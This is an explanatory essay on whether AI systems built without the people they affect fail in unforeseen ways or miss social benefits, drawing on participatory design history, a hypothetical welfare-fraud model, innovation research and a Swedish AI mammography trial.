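# Whether AI systems built without the people they affect fail in unforeseen ways and miss social benefits

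## What it means to build AI without the people it affects

Participation in AI means that people whose lives an AI system changes, whether or not they use it, take some part in choosing, designing, testing or overseeing it. Researchers usually call these people stakeholders, though "affected people" is plainer. International bodies, governments and campaign groups now routinely recommend participation, for a mixture of reasons. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, collected 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations and sorted the benefits they promised. Of these organisations, 26 expected participation to help developers understand a system's surroundings better, 22 expected it to help them anticipate risks better, and 26 wanted it to move some decision-making power away from developers. Evidence can support or refute the first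 two expectations, but the wish to move power rests at least partly on a view about who ought to decide, which evidence about results can't settle.

### A welfare-fraud model and the people around it

Suppose a city's welfare office wants a model that scores each new benefits application for fraud risk. A caseworker investigates the high-scoring applications, and the rest go through. Amsterdam, for example, has tried to build such a model. Speed is part of the appeal of AI in welfare. According to *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), automation can get money to claimants sooner, but it often makes decisions less accurate, and the errors can include unfair denials and false accusations. A wrongful flag occurs when the model marks someone for investigation who did nothing wrong.

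The caseworkers are the model's users because they operate it. The applicants are its decision subjects because it informs decisions about them, though they may never see the screen. The applicants' children are neither, since the model doesn't score them for fraud, but they also go without if the office freezes their family's payments during an investigation.

The people who use an AI system or are affected by it know different things, so it matters which of them a developer talks to. A caseworker knows which flags waste time, while an applicant with three part-time jobs knows why an honest person might report a different income every month. In *Which Humans?* (2025), Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues make the same distinction for the algorithms that child-welfare agencies use, and they want caseworkers, foster children and foster families all involved. In *Reimagining AI in Social Work*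 (2024), social workers insisted on helping to design any new system they would have to use, and several said families should help too.

Children are hard to include because someone else has to speak for them and may get it wrong. One researcher on public-sector projects told Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, that children are stakeholders with no agency, since the law does not let them make the decisions. It is also hard to decide who counts as affected. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) point to people with only an indirect connection to a system, such as those whose online posts become training data, and ask whether everyone is a stakeholder once a system faces the whole public. A city's fraud model at least has a list of applicants, but a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list of the people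 it affects.

### Where in a project people can come in

Affected people can take part as early as problem formulation, the choice of what a system should predict or do, which comes before anyone trains a model. The welfare office could try to predict deliberate fraud, or all overpayments, including those caused by a confusing form. It could use the same records to find people who are missing money they are entitled to. It could also decide that it needs more caseworkers instead of a model. Mihalcea and colleagues want projects to start with the problem, without assuming that AI is the answer.

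Data and labels come next. A fraud model learns from past cases labeled as fraud, and those labels reflect what earlier investigators looked for and whom they chose to investigate. If the investigators recorded honest mistakes and deliberate deceit under the same code, the model will learn to find both. A caseworker who had used that code for years could quickly tell the developers that it covers both.

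Design covers the features the model uses, the explanation it shows, and the threshold above which it flags a case. The threshold affects both how many frauds the office catches and how many innocent people it investigates. In an invented set of 10,000 applications, 300 are fraudulent. With a low threshold, the model flags 1,000 people and catches 200 frauds, which leaves 800 wrongful flags. With a higher one, it flags 400 and catches 140, which leaves 260. Moving from the low threshold to the high one spares 540 innocent people an investigation and lets 60 more frauds through. The office can't decide from statistics alone whether to make that exchange, and an applicant may well answer differently from a finance director.

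In testing, people try a prototype or the office runs a pilot, by which time the system's purpose is usually fixed. Deployment raises questions that have little to do with the model's accuracy, such as whether payments stop during an investigation and what the letter to the applicant looks like. Oversight continues as long as the system is in use, through appeals, complaints, audits and boards that can order changes.

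Where participation happens, it tends to cluster at the two ends of this sequence. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) coded 131 documented participatory projects, many of them under more than one stage. People took part in problem formulation in 85 projects, in governance in 72, and in model development in only 9. The collection includes only projects with a record of participation, so the counts don't show how common participation is across AI as a whole.

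### How much say people get

Involving people at the right stage achieves little if nobody has to listen to them. The usual way to describe degrees of influence comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. In 1969 she published *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, which ranks eight kinds of participation, or rungs, by how far citizens determine the outcome. The right-hand column below applies these rungs to the fraud model.

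| Rung | Arnstein's band | What it could look like for the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A claimants' organisation runs the programme and decides whether to use a model at all |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Claimants hold most seats on the board that approves the model, or can veto it |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The office and a claimants' organisation negotiate the design, under rules neither can change alone |
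| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few claimants sit on an advisory panel, and the office judges whether their advice is feasible |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The office runs a survey or a public hearing |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The office publishes a leaflet about the model |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | The office offers claimants classes in filling in forms when they complain about the model |
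| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | A hand-picked committee signs an endorsement |

The important division is between rungs five and six. On rung five and below, people may give their views, even at length, but officials decide. In AI, "consultation" generally means any arrangement in which people give their views and the developer decides. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the ladder's tokenistic middle rungs. From rung six up, officials can't simply go ahead on their own. In Philadelphia, residents of the Model Cities neighbourhood won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, money to hire their own planners, and a rule that no plan went to the city council until officials had settled any differences with them. Arnstein calls this a veto, although federal law left the final decision to the council.

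Co-design, in which affected people share in the design decisions, has no rung of its own on the ladder of participation. It is partnership if the office must build what the workshop agreed, and placation if the office may discard the result. Critics call it participation-washing when an office presents a system as legitimate because it consulted people, even though they could not change the system.

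Arnstein called her ladder a simplification, said that real life might need 150 rungs, and warned that neither officials nor the poor are a single bloc. The ladder also ranks power, not results, and in one of her own cases residents changed a plan through consultation, which is rung four. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Delgado and colleagues, whose four-step scale runs from consulting people to letting them own the process, also decline to say that every project should aim for the top.

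### Two claims about consequences and one about rights

The case for participation contains two causal claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is about unanticipated failures, meaning harms or breakdowns that the developers did not foresee before deployment. Suppose the fraud model goes live and wrongly flags hundreds of people with irregular earnings. To attribute this to the absence of applicants, we need an account of what would have happened if they had been involved and all else had been equal. Some applicant would have had to know about the problem and raise it. The developers must not have known about it already, because if they knew and went ahead, they failed to act on the problem rather than to foresee it. They must also have been able and willing to act on what they heard. The comparison has to hold time and money equal because participation takes both, and a developer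 who spent the same amount on more testing might have found the same fault.

The other claim is that society misses benefits because nobody built a useful system, or because somebody built it in a less useful form. This claim holds only if affected people would have asked for the useful system or for something that led to it, someone could have built and paid for it, people would have used it, and the gain would have exceeded whatever the same money bought instead. This is much harder to check than a claim about failures, because an unbuilt system leaves no complaints, court cases or audits behind.

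In *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, Parthasarathy and Katzman (2024) argue that AI systems built without the people they affect fail in unforeseen ways and miss social benefits, and they give an example of each. Their example of failure is One Laptop per Child, a scheme to give computers to children from poor families around the world. The laptops were hard to use, broke often and depended on unreliable electricity, which Parthasarathy and Katzman blame on a design process with little input from the people it was for. It wasn't an AI project, but the argument carries over. Their example of a benefit comes from Pittsburgh, where computer scientists went to community meetings, heard from residents about pollution from a nearby factory, and worked with them to build a system that combined smell reports, video of the smokestacks and air-quality data. The US Environmental Protection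 Agency agreed to review the factory, and within a year its parent company announced that the factory would close. This doesn't prove that the data led to the closure, but it does make it fairly plausible that nobody would have built the system without the meetings, whereas there is usually little evidence of what would have happened without participation.

The moral claim is separate from both. It holds that people have a right to a say in what governs their lives, whatever the result. Delgado and colleagues call this the normative motive for participation and distinguish it from the instrumental motive of getting better outcomes. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in its *General Comment No. 7* (2018), treats participation as a human right and reads the disability convention as obliging states to consult disabled people closely and involve them actively. Someone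 who holds this view would not give it up on learning that projects that consult people fail as often as others, just as people don't abandon elections because voters sometimes choose badly. Conversely, participation might prevent many failures even if nobody had a right to it.

### From union projects to participatory AI

The people who first practised participation in computing made both the moral and the practical claims for it. In January 1971 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a project with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to give workers more influence over the computers entering their workplaces. It produced textbooks, training programmes and technology agreements. Swedish and Danish projects followed in the later 1970s. *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) describes one at a Swedish locomotive repair shop, where the first complaint was about how much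 time a new planning system allowed for each task. After workers and researchers studied the system together, they objected to its assumption that the work needed little skill and that planning belonged to management alone. The union's own investigation then found problems with materials and job design that were holding back production.

Ehn's *Scandinavian Design*, a participant's account, describes the approach as both democracy at work and a promise that skilled users help to make better products. New labour laws gave workplace democracy limited support. From 1977, Swedish employers had to negotiate with the local union before any major change in production. If the talks failed, the employer still decided, so the union's power fell short of a veto on Arnstein's ladder.

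The best-known project, UTOPIA (1981 to 1984), had newspaper graphics workers try out future tools using mock-ups, with paper boxes standing in for a mouse and a laser printer. A system based largely on their specification reached trials at several newspapers, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, report that the vendor ran short of capital and the system never went into use. Their sharper criticism is that the project served the graphics workers, with little sign that it helped the women who typed in the text, whose jobs the new technology also threatened. When a project involves only some of the people it affects, those people may gain at the others' expense.

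The slogan "Nothing about us without us" came to this field from the disability movement. Charlton (1998) writes in *Nothing About Us Without Us* that he first heard it in South Africa in 1993 from two leaders of Disabled People South Africa, who had heard it from an Eastern European speaker at an international conference. AI took up participation late, and 96 of Mushkani's 131 projects began in 2021 or later. Participation may have lost some of its political purpose as it spread. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that participatory design was a political project backed by unions and became a method for designers when it moved to North America.

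Mihalcea and colleagues, like Parthasarathy and Katzman, hold that developers who leave out affected people will miss harms and leave useful systems unbuilt. The opposing view is that expert design, careful testing and ordinary user feedback are enough to catch the failures that matter and find the systems worth building. Pandey and Saxena take a third position, that consultation alone changes little, because institutions can record what people tell them and deploy the system largely unchanged unless those people have some power to decide.

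## Why leaving people out could cause failures and lost benefits

Supporters of participation give at least five explanations for how leaving people out could cause failures and lost benefits. One can be right where another is wrong, and they imply different ways of involving people.

### Knowledge that is hard to move

One explanation comes from Friedrich Hayek's argument about economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that a lot of useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. A board of experts might have the best scientific knowledge and still lack this kind. Statistics leave it out because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. Nearly everyone therefore knows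 something that others can use only by leaving the decision to that person or making it with their active cooperation.

In the welfare office's records, two applicants' earnings both fall from €1,400 to €900 in a month. One is hiding a job, while the other works at a warehouse that cancels shifts by text message. Their records look the same, but the second applicant could explain the drop in a sentence.

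Hayek thought that prices solved much of this problem in a market, since buyers who dislike a product stop buying it and the maker needn't know why. A welfare applicant can't switch to another office, so his argument gives more reason to listen to the people affected by public systems than to buyers of consumer products. But it doesn't straightforwardly support consultation, because he denied that people could solve the problem by passing all their knowledge to a central board, which is roughly what a consultation attempts. He wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot. He also said that this person needs information about the wider system, and an applicant may know nothing about the office's budget or legal duties.

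Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, defines the stickiness of a piece of information in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) as the extra cost of moving it to a given place in a form that a given person can use. Information can be sticky because its owner can't put it into words, as swimmers usually can't say how they stay afloat, or because the recipient lacks the background to use it. It can also be sticky because there is so much of it and nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. Users start with information about their needs, and makers start with information about possible solutions, so whichever of them designs the product initially lacks some of the information the design requires.

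von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, traced how this happened with two machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One of them used a camera to find metal patterns on circuit boards. Factory staff had sent the developers some sample boards, which happened to be green, and the camera worked well in the laboratory. In the factory it sometimes failed, and the developers found that it couldn't pick out the patterns on light yellow boards. The staff had always known that the boards varied in colour, but they didn't know that the developers would care, and the developers hadn't thought to ask.

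The two factory machines had 22 problems that surprised everyone. In 5 of them, the factory staff knew something that the designers didn't and could easily have told them. In 10, the designers already had the relevant fact but missed its significance. For instance, they knew the factory used solder paste, but they tested with adhesive tape and so didn't discover that parts slid sideways on the mounds of paste. The other 7 arose from changes that people made after the machines were installed. Asking the staff beforehand would therefore have supplied the missing fact in fewer than a quarter of the cases. The staff and designers worked for the same company. Welfare applicants may know more that the designers don't, but they also have reason to be guarded with an office that can stop their payments.

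A general question such as "what should we know?" would probably not have brought up the colour of the boards. Von Hippel describes a more promising method, in which maker and user pass a prototype back and forth. A Danish bakery used this method to develop a frozen cake for a British retailer, intended for a kind of social gathering that Danes don't hold. It sent five revised versions in three months, and neither side had to explain everything it knew about baking or British parties. A welfare office could likewise show applicants a draft of the letter it sends after a flag and watch where they get stuck.

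Knowledge about an AI system can also be scattered among people who neither develop it nor are subject to the decisions it informs. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who is eligible for welfare. They asked participants to correct a map of the system that was based mainly on the city's public register of algorithms. City staff added the political bodies that approve such tools, and people from civil-society groups added complaint channels missing from the register. Staff of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, asked whether applicants knew which data the tool used and pointed out that the data might be out of date. The researchers could then identify hazards that the register alone didn't show, including wrongful denial of benefits. Only eight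 people took part, none of them as applicants, and the hazards were possible failures that nobody had observed.

### What people lower down can see

Standpoint theorists make the bolder claim that "some things are best understood from the standpoints of those who are less powerful," as *Standpoint Then and Now* puts it. The idea goes back to Marxist arguments about workers, and feminist scholars developed it from the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* sets out three claims: that social position shapes what people know, that marginalised people are better placed to notice some things and ask some questions, and that research, especially on power, should start from their lives. In an example it borrows from Terri Elliot, one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a stack of stairs and no ramp.

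The theory also explains why people at the bottom should have the advantage. They have to learn how those above them think, while those above can manage without understanding them. Māori in New Zealand had to learn English to get by under colonial rule, but the colonisers didn't need to learn Māori. Similarly, a welfare claimant learns what the office counts as income and which answers make a caseworker suspicious, and she also knows what her working week is like. The official who sets the rules can do the job without knowing what her week is like. Experiments on perspective-taking, such as those in *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders*, are relevant to whether people in the official's position can work this out for themselves.

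According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, standpoint theorists usually claim an advantage for a group's perspective only on politically contested topics connected with that group's subordination. Claimants have no special insight into whether a sample is large enough. The entry adds that such limited claims are often uncontroversial, since everyone accepts that a mechanic knows better than a car's owner what is wrong with the car.

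Everyone has a perspective, but in standpoint theory people achieve a standpoint together, by comparing experiences and struggling to change their situation. Belonging to a group is not enough. A claimant whom the model wrongly flags may assume that she filled in the form badly. A claimants' organisation that has handled 200 such cases may notice that nearly all involve irregular shifts. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) criticises AI projects that cite standpoint theory and then simply recruit more people from a marginalised demographic. On this view, the welfare office should consult the organisation before picking a few claimants from its own list, although an organisation can neglect some of the people it represents.

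Philosophers such as Helen Longino and Susan Hekman have objected that the theory undermines itself. If everyone's knowledge depends on social position, nobody can judge neutrally whether one position is better than another. Defenders have replies, but the welfare office doesn't need to settle the argument. If claimants say that irregular shifts trigger flags, the office can check its own records. Claimants only need to suggest something to check that staff wouldn't have thought of, even if they don't understand the welfare system better than anyone else.

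### Choosing the wrong problem

Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Mismatches* that some ideas for AI systems are "doomed before the first line of code is written". They reviewed 774 cases of AI use, 261 of which had caused harm, and looked for gaps between how well a model needed to perform and how well it realistically could. A phone can recognise its owner's face reliably because it compares one face with one stored record. Identifying a suspect from surveillance footage is much harder because the light and camera angle vary. Police use of facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests. Their own example of an early-stage idea is a system that approves or refuses benefits by inferring fraud from credit reports and social media.

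A project can also fail because its model accurately predicts the wrong thing. Suppose the welfare office trains its model to find overpayments, on the assumption that overpayment means fraud. To use invented numbers, the model flags 1,000 claims in a test, and 900 of them turn out to be overpaid. The developers report that 90% of the flags were correct. But if 800 of those overpayments came from a confusing question on the form, the office has found 100 frauds and put 800 people under investigation who had misunderstood the form. A better model might find 950 overpayments without finding any more fraud. Testing how well the model finds overpayments won't reveal that overpayment was the wrong target. Someone who had filled in the form could have pointed out the confusing question before the project began.

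San Francisco's school district used an algorithm to assign children to schools. It failed because its modelling assumptions clashed with families' actual priorities and constraints, according to research by Robertson and others cited in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023). Later repairs can also make a system worse. Saxena and colleagues report that when the data are severely biased, techniques for removing bias sometimes amplify it.

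This research is good evidence that early choices matter, but weaker evidence about who should make them. Saxena and colleagues turned their findings into seven charts that development teams can use to spot a bad idea early. The five researchers refined the charts with about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers. If experts can use these charts to recognise a doomed project, participation isn't the only remedy. However, the team was largely working with hindsight, and one chart covers how serious an error would be, which the team wants "relevant stakeholders" to discuss. A family that has lived through a frozen payment knows more about the harm an error does than a data scientist who can estimate how often the fraud model will be wrong.

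### Records that hold the institution's view

An institution's records about people cover what its staff had reason to write down. In the US county that Kuo and colleagues studied, the housing that becomes available can serve fewer than half of the people who are homeless, so an algorithm scores each housing applicant from 1 to 10. It uses government records to predict three events over the next year if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency-room visits, a psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and a jail booking. All three are events that an agency records, so a very ill man who avoids hospitals and the police could get a low score even when the algorithm works as its designers intended.

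The county had sensible reasons for using records. Its earlier questionnaire asked people whether they had exchanged sex for money or run drugs for someone, and officials worried that the answers were inaccurate and that the questions could retraumatise people. The county also lets workers run an alternative assessment, based on applicants' own reports, when they think the score doesn't reflect someone's vulnerability. So the county foresaw at least part of the problem, and to that extent a bad score is not an unforeseen failure.

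Sometimes the records have no category for what happened. *Equity Bias* (2026) applies the philosophical idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't understand or express an experience because the shared concepts for it are missing. It argues that AI systems that leave out the experiences of underrepresented groups can produce false positives and false negatives that damage people's health. A simple example of a missing category is a welfare office that uses the same code for honest mistakes and fraud. Collecting more records with that code wouldn't help distinguish them.

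New labels can have the same fault. Suppose developers ask ten people to judge whether claimants' excuses for missed appointments are believable. Two of the ten have lived on benefits and know that the office's letters often arrive late, but the other eight don't. If the developers settle disagreements by majority vote, they throw away the judgement of the two who knew most, a risk that *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* warns about. The model then doesn't learn what those two know, even though the developers recruited them.

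### People who stop trusting the system

Leaving people out could also change how they behave once the system is running. In *AI Risk Atlas*, a catalogue of AI risks, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) of IBM say that developers who leave out affected communities will find it harder to win their trust and may face "societal backlash". A claimant who believes the fraud model punishes irregular earnings might stop reporting small jobs, which would make the data less accurate, or not apply at all. Caseworkers who think the flags are useless might dismiss them without reading them, and the office would then get no benefit from the model it paid for.

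This is the least well supported of the five explanations. The catalogue's entry gives no evidence for it, and it holds only if exclusion lowers trust and lower trust changes what people do. Claimants may distrust the model because they already distrust the office, in which case inviting them to a workshop won't help much. Consultation could also lead people to trust a bad system more than they should.

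Even so, if applicants give up on complaining, an office with few other ways of learning about its mistakes may not hear about them at all. The Dutch city's own assessment of its eligibility tool described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", and nobody tracked error rates. de Troya and colleagues warn that staff may be handling complaints one by one without looking for patterns.

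### Which explanations predict failures and which predict forgone benefits

Biased records would mainly cause failures, because the office builds a system that then misjudges people. Lost trust would mainly cause lost benefits, because a working system doesn't help people who avoid it, though lost trust can also cause failures if people withhold information. The other three explanations predict both. An official who doesn't know how claimants live may build a model that flags the wrong people, and may never think of a tool to find people who haven't received money they are owed. Choosing the wrong problem can lead to a system that fails, and it also keeps the office's only team of developers from building a useful one that year.

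Studies of innovation suggest that many good ideas begin with users. BBVA OpenMind's *innovation by users* reports that users developed about 80% of the most important innovations in scientific instruments, and that between 10% and nearly 40% of users in various fields develop or modify products. But when users can build what they want, as those scientists could, society may not lose much if a manufacturer ignores them. Welfare claimants can't build a tool that depends on the welfare office's records, so their ideas are more likely to go unused.

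Asking people what they need may not be enough, either. Von Hippel and von Krogh propose that people often discover a need and its solution together, as when someone comes across a new device and realises it would fix something they had never thought of as a problem. If so, a developer would learn more by letting people try things than by surveying them.

People may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that the community a system affects should decide whether it does social good, and that the test should be whether it widens what people can do and be. A benefits finder or a system that answers blind people's questions about their surroundings might pass this test, but a fraud model that saves the city money could fail it.

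### A simple model of what asking is worth

The following formula is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented:

**net gain from asking = q × a × L − C**

Here *q* is the chance that asking affected people reveals a serious fault that the team would otherwise miss, *a* is the chance that the team then acts on it, *L* is the loss that acting avoids, and *C* is the cost of asking. With *q* at 0.2, *a* at 0.5 and *L* at €5 million, asking avoids an expected loss of €500,000. If asking costs €100,000, the net gain is €400,000. The other rows of the table each change one number.

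| Case | q | a | L | C | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.5 | €5 million | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| The team almost never acts | 0.2 | 0.02 | €5 million | €100,000 | −€80,000 |
| The team would find most faults anyway | 0.02 | 0.5 | €5 million | €100,000 | −€50,000 |
| Asking is slow and expensive | 0.2 | 0.5 | €5 million | €600,000 | −€100,000 |

People on all three sides of the participation debate can agree that a serious failure is expensive. Those who want affected people involved think that *q* is high, that *C* is modest, and that developers will often act on what they hear. Those who trust expert design and testing think that *q* is low, because the team would find most of the faults anyway. They also count delay, and the testing that the money could have bought, as part of *C*. Pandey and Saxena, who doubt that consultation changes much, can accept a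 high *q*, but they argue that *a* is close to zero unless affected people have some power over the decision. If the other numbers stay as in the starting case, asking pays for itself only if *a* is above 0.1.

Good estimates of these quantities are hard to find. In the factory study, asking could have prevented 5 of the 22 problems, or about 0.2, but that is a share of all the surprises, while *q* is the chance that asking in a given project turns up a serious one. Each machine had at least two of these preventable problems, so asking would have helped both projects, though perhaps not much. Most of the faults that were there from the start were found within a month of installation, so *L* should include only the damage done before the team would have found and fixed the fault anyway. That damage may be a few bad batches for a factory, but it may be a month's rent for a family whose payments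 stop.

The cost of asking is no easier to estimate. Von Hippel cites a study by Teece of 26 projects that moved technology between countries, in which passing on the know-how took an average of 19% of the budget, with a range of 2% to 59%. On a €2 million project, 19% is €380,000, which would cut the gain in the starting case to €120,000. Transferring a manufacturing process is a much bigger job than interviewing claimants, so the true figure may be far lower. The method of asking affects both *q* and *C*. Kuo and colleagues used eight short comic strips, one for each main part of the housing algorithm's design, partly because many homeless people have trouble reading. People with no knowledge of AI gave specific criticisms of the design.

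The formula also leaves out who pays. The welfare office pays for asking, while much of the loss from a bad model falls on claimants. If claimants bear €4.5 million of the €5 million loss and the office counts only its own €500,000, it expects to avoid €50,000 of losses by spending €100,000. It will therefore decide not to ask, even though asking would have left society as a whole €400,000 better off.

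## Why experts, testing and user feedback might be enough

A welfare office can find faults in its fraud model without asking claimants. It can draw on caseworkers who have dealt with claimants for years, try the model in one district before using it across the city, and monitor the results. A company that sells to the public has a further check, because customers who dislike a product can stop paying for it. People who think these methods are enough can accept that developers don't foresee everything, as long as they believe that asking affected people as well would add too little to be worth the time and money.

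### What experts can work out for themselves

Experts often have the relevant facts. In von Hippel and Tyre's factory study, the designers overlooked facts they already had twice as often as they lacked facts the staff had. They might have prevented more problems by thinking harder about what they knew than by asking more questions.

Don Norman, a design researcher who had long argued for products that suit their users, took a similar line in *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (2005). Human-centred design means studying the people who will use a product and fitting the product to them. Norman pointed out that many successful objects came about without it. Early car makers copied the seating and steering of horse-drawn carriages, then tried tillers, rods and other hand and foot controls until they settled on today's layout. They made no systematic studies of drivers, yet people worldwide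 learn to drive. Norman argued that the layout succeeded because the makers understood the activity of driving. He doubted that imagining the user as a 37-year-old single mother studying for an MBA at night had ever helped anyone lay out a control panel.

On this advice, the welfare office should study what claiming involves: collecting payslips, adding up earnings from several jobs, and reporting them by a deadline. Norman's follow-up, *HCD harmful?*, told designers to concentrate on what happens when something goes wrong, since almost every real situation is a special case. A designer who traced what happens when an employer cancels a shift after a claimant has reported expected earnings could find the problem with irregular incomes without inviting a claimant to a meeting. But the designer would first have to know that employers cancel shifts at short notice, and the easiest way to learn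 that is from a worker whose shifts get cancelled.

Norman's essay also supports the case for experts less than its title suggests. The people who improved cars drove them and heard from customers, but few people who build fraud models have lived on benefits. Norman accepted that good human-centred design avoids failures. He complained that it doesn't produce great products, and challenged readers to name one major technology that came from it. His challenge counts against the claim that society misses useful inventions when people are left out, but does little to rebut the claim about failures. He warned that most designers don't understand the activity they design for well enough to ignore users safely. Norman also chose his own examples, whereas reviews of user involvement in software count successes and failures across many projects.

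### What participants can get wrong

Norman also complained that companies listen to users too much. Some software firms that were proud of acting on users' requests made their programs harder to understand with every revision. Southwest Airlines, by contrast, ignored its passengers' two most common complaints, that it didn't reserve seats or transfer bags to other airlines. Doing either would have slowed its turnaround at airports, and passengers preferred cheap, reliable flights. Southwest eventually gave in on seating and began assigning seats in January 2026.

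People may also reject something they would later value. Norman observed that the violin, which takes years to learn and can injure the player, would fail any human-centred review. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model* (2025) says that some users object to any change, and cites people who are still angry that Apple rotated the logo on its laptop lids. A caseworker who dislikes a new model may have found a fault in it or may be used to the old form.

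Workshops may also attract an unrepresentative group. A claimant with three part-time jobs is unlikely to be free on a Tuesday afternoon, so the office may hear mostly from people who work regular hours and share few of her problems. Norman worried that fitting a product closely to one group makes it worse for others, as arguably happened when the UTOPIA project served graphics workers and did little for typists. Also, few claimants have any training in statistics.

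How much these objections matter depends on what the office wants from the people it asks. If a claimant reports that the office's letters arrive after the deadline, staff can check the postmarks, whether or not she is typical or understands statistics. But whom the claimants represent matters a great deal if the office wants them to choose how many innocent people the model may flag. The lack of representative participants is therefore a stronger argument against letting a workshop settle such choices than against using it to look for faults.

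### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that experts and careful testing can produce a system that helps people comes from medicine. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the AI-supported group, a system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 9 or below, two read those scoring 10, and the system marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists always made the final decision.

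Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. The missed cancers, which came to light before the next screening round or within two years, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. False alarms hardly differed, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Hernström and colleagues also found that radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings.

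A trial like this can reveal things nobody could have described beforehand. The researchers told radiologists to call women back if the AI put them in its highest-risk group, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously false. The radiologists called back only 38.9% of that group. If they had trusted the AI more, there might have been many more false alarms. Patients and radiologists couldn't have predicted the 38.9% figure in interviews, and running the software on old images wouldn't have produced it.

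It is less clear what part patients played. Two of the researchers designed the trial with input from two others. Hernström and colleagues don't describe a role for patients in the design, though patients may still have had one. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, says it works with radiologists every day to improve the system, so users at least have a part in its development. The invitation letter told the women about the trial, and they could decline to take part, but the ethics authority waived written consent. Only 172 of 106,106 women opted out, which is weak evidence of approval because people tend to stick with a default and some may not have read the letter.

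British researchers have given women a larger role in similar studies. A group of women advised on the protocol for *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of a Google system, and two of them sat on the steering committee. According to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, patients have been involved in another study, EDITH, from the beginning. In both cases the women helped to shape the research, which is different from helping to build the AI.

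The Swedish result is strong, but breast screening suits expert design unusually well. A pathologist can establish whether a woman had cancer, and a cancer registry will usually show which cases the radiologists missed. The women being screened and the radiologists also want much the same thing. By contrast, a welfare office rarely investigates applications its fraud model scores as low risk, so it doesn't learn which frauds it missed. Whether an overpayment was fraud can also be a matter of judgement. Even within medicine, breast screening is close to the best case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit for image-reading tasks in breast screening and colonoscopy.

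Even in breast screening, patients might have raised points that the trial didn't settle. The AI group had 21 more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, and nine of these were of intermediate grade. Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that finding such cases could add to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A woman facing surgery may weigh that risk differently from a radiologist. The researchers also couldn't compare the AI's performance between ethnic groups, because Swedish clinics, for privacy reasons, don't record ethnicity. Up to 35% of the women the programme serves have an immigrant background. A patient group might have wanted that comparison, or might have cared more about privacy.

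### Delay has victims too

Each month spent consulting people about a good system delays its benefits by a month. In the trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, which suggests that a programme screening 100,000 women a year would find about 140 more with AI. If a consultation held up the system for a year, most of those 140 women would learn of their cancer later, and for some of them that would matter a lot. These women are easy to overlook because they would never know that the delay had affected them.

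But testing takes time as well. The first women joined the Swedish trial in April 2021, and the result on missed cancers appeared in January 2026. A few months of interviews with patients could have run alongside the trial without delaying it. Until someone has tested a system, nobody knows whether delaying it will lead to deaths or protect people. Anyone wrongly accused of fraud because of a bad model would have been better off if the office had taken another year before using it.

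### Products that people choose

Chatbots are a striking example of a technology that spread before its developers consulted the public. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 700 million by August, according to TechBriefly (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record some participation after ChatGPT had reached this scale. In September 2025 the company revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, partly in response to public input, and the next month mental health experts guided an update.

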